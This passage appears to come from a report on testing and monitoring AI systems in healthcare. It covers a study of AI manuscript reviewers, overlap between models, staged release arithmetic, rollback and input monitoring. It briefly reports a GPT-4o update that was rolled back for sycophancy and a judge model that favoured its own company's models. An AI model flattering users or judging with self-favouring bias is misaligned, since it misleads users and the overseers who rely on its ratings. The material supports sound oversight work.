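An AI reviewer could help if it notices problems that human experts miss. In the experiment with teaching videos, the AI system caught the mistake about DNA copying that all 12 raters had accepted. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied this on a larger scale by having GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review 82 manuscripts that *Nature* or its sister journals later published. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from these models and from the journals' own reviewers.

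The scientists asked whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often (86.2% against 92.3%), but they did better overall because they were more often significant and well supported. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human reviewers.

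Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while one human review contained 72. Kim and colleagues think this limit handicapped the AI reviewers. It may instead have raised their percentages, since a reviewer limited to five criticisms has a reason to leave out small corrections.

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no close match in any human review. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, and 48% met all three standards, so about 12 of every 100 AI criticisms were both new and fully useful. But the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that human reviewers made, so replacing the humans would have lost more than half of their criticisms.

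#### How much a second model adds

A second AI reviewer added less than a second human did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this gap comes from review length, since human reviews averaged about nine criticisms and AI reviews about four, and longer lists contain more pairs that do not match. Length alone would explain roughly a twofold difference, but the actual difference was at least sixfold.

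The same overlap limits what a panel of models can find. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the human reviewers' points, and three together raised 46%. If each of the three had raised 27% independently, the combined figure would have been about 61%. Some points may be easier to notice than others, which would produce the same shortfall even if the models had nothing else in common.

Two reviewers' criticisms can overlap because both found the same real flaw, so overlap alone does not show that they share mistakes. But Kim and colleagues identified 16 weaknesses that recurred among the AI reviewers and that the human reviewers did not share. Three of these accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: a poor grasp of a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers with many files, and exaggerating minor problems. If two models both lose track of long documents, adding the second may not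 help with a patient record of hundreds of pages.

A model used as a judge may also rate models from the same company too favourably. When Anthropic compared different judges for Petri, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as better behaved than other judges did. Anthropic describes the evidence for this bias as slight.

A second model, like a second human reader, helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. A hospital could test whether it does by planting errors in summaries and counting how many both models miss.

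### Tests from real use, limited release and monitoring

Real cases can contain combinations that neither a person nor a model would invent. A vendor can collect real cases before, during or after a release.

| Method | What it can catch | How soon | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a new version on past cases | Familiar cases that the new version handles badly | Before release | Staff who check the results, and patients whose records they use |
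| Limited release | New failures that occur among the early users | Days to months | The early users |
| Incident monitoring | Any failure that someone notices and reports | After the harm, often much later | Everyone affected before the repair |

If the vendor updates the model behind the hospital's discharge summaries, staff can run the new version on last month's records before it goes live and compare the results with summaries that physicians have already corrected. If the new version has started to misread drugs taken weekly, staff could discover it within a day, provided the records include patients on those drugs and staff compare the doses.

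Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from earlier use or from a small trial with real users. They hope that past queries will resemble future ones for many kinds of risk, but say that such data cannot account for changes over time.

#### Why a small release can limit the harm

A limited release can reveal failures that nobody imagined, because the system meets situations that arise with real patients and staff. Suppose a new version makes a harmful error in one of every 2,000 summaries, and someone reports 5% of these errors. The 5% is optimistic, since hospital reporting systems picked up between 1% and 6% of the problems in the comparisons that Shebl and colleagues cite. Suppose also that the vendor then takes another 30 days to receive the report, find the cause and withdraw the version, and that the system writes 100,000 summaries a day at full scale.

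| Share of summaries from the new version | Harmful errors a day | Average wait for an error that someone will report | Errors by then | Errors in the next 30 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 40 days | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 10% | 5 | 4 days | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| 100% | 50 | 0.4 days | 20 | 1,500 | 1,520 |

The number of errors before the first reportable one is the same in every row, because on average it takes 20 errors to produce one report. A small release prevents harm to patients only during the time it takes for the report to arrive and the vendor to respond. It therefore helps most with failures that are discovered slowly, such as a wrong kidney value that a family doctor relies on weeks later.

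Finding those failures also takes time. If the vendor starts at 1% and expands to everyone after a week without reports, there is an 84% chance that no reportable error will have occurred by then. If people report only 5% of failures, 7,000 summaries without a report still allow a failure rate of nearly 0.9% by the rule of three. The hospital's 500 clean summaries would give a lower limit of 0.6% if reviewers noticed every failure.

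The vendor can learn faster by watching the early users more closely. If physicians compared every early summary with the patient's record and caught half of the errors before the summaries went out, they would find the first error after about four days. Checking 1,000 summaries a day at five minutes each would take 83 hours of physicians' time daily. The burden then falls mainly on the vendor or the hospital instead of the patients, which seems fairer, since patients usually don't choose to be early users.

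The choice of early users also affects which failures a gradual release can find. A hospital with good record-keeping and enthusiastic staff is the easiest place to start, but it may have few of the outdated records or transfers between wards that cause problems elsewhere. Including a less convenient hospital in the first stage would slow the release but make it more informative.

#### What a rollback can undo

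A rollback means restoring the previous version. OpenAI was able to roll back the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it, partly because users noticed the problem themselves. The summary vendor would have to keep the old version ready to run and decide in advance who may order a rollback. Staff would also need a record of which version wrote each summary, because a rollback does not correct letters family doctors have already received.

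Restoring the old model would not have fixed the problem with the recorded conversations in the invented hospital. The model had not changed, and the old version might have misread the new notes in the same way. The hospital would have had to disconnect the recording software, so a useful rollback plan has to cover data sources as well as the model.

#### Watching for changes before anyone complains

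Incident reports can reveal any kind of failure, but only after someone has noticed it and connected it to the AI system. Regular checks of random summaries do not depend on complaints, but they find rare errors slowly. If staff checked 50 summaries a day and noticed every error, they would still take an average of 40 days to find one that occurs once in 2,000 summaries.

Jones and colleagues propose running their forecasts continuously during deployment, so that developers can see whether the riskiest queries are getting closer to producing a known unwanted behaviour. The forecasts would still need a score for each behaviour, but newer data would make them less vulnerable to changes in how people use the model.

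The hospital could also monitor what goes into the system, which doesn't require knowing which failure to expect. Staff could get an automatic alert when notes come from a new program, become much longer or start to contain dialogue. Most of these changes would be harmless, and checking each one would take someone's time. But an alert could have gone off on the recording software's first day, and a physician could have compared a few of the new summaries with the original conversations before any summaries reached a family doctor.
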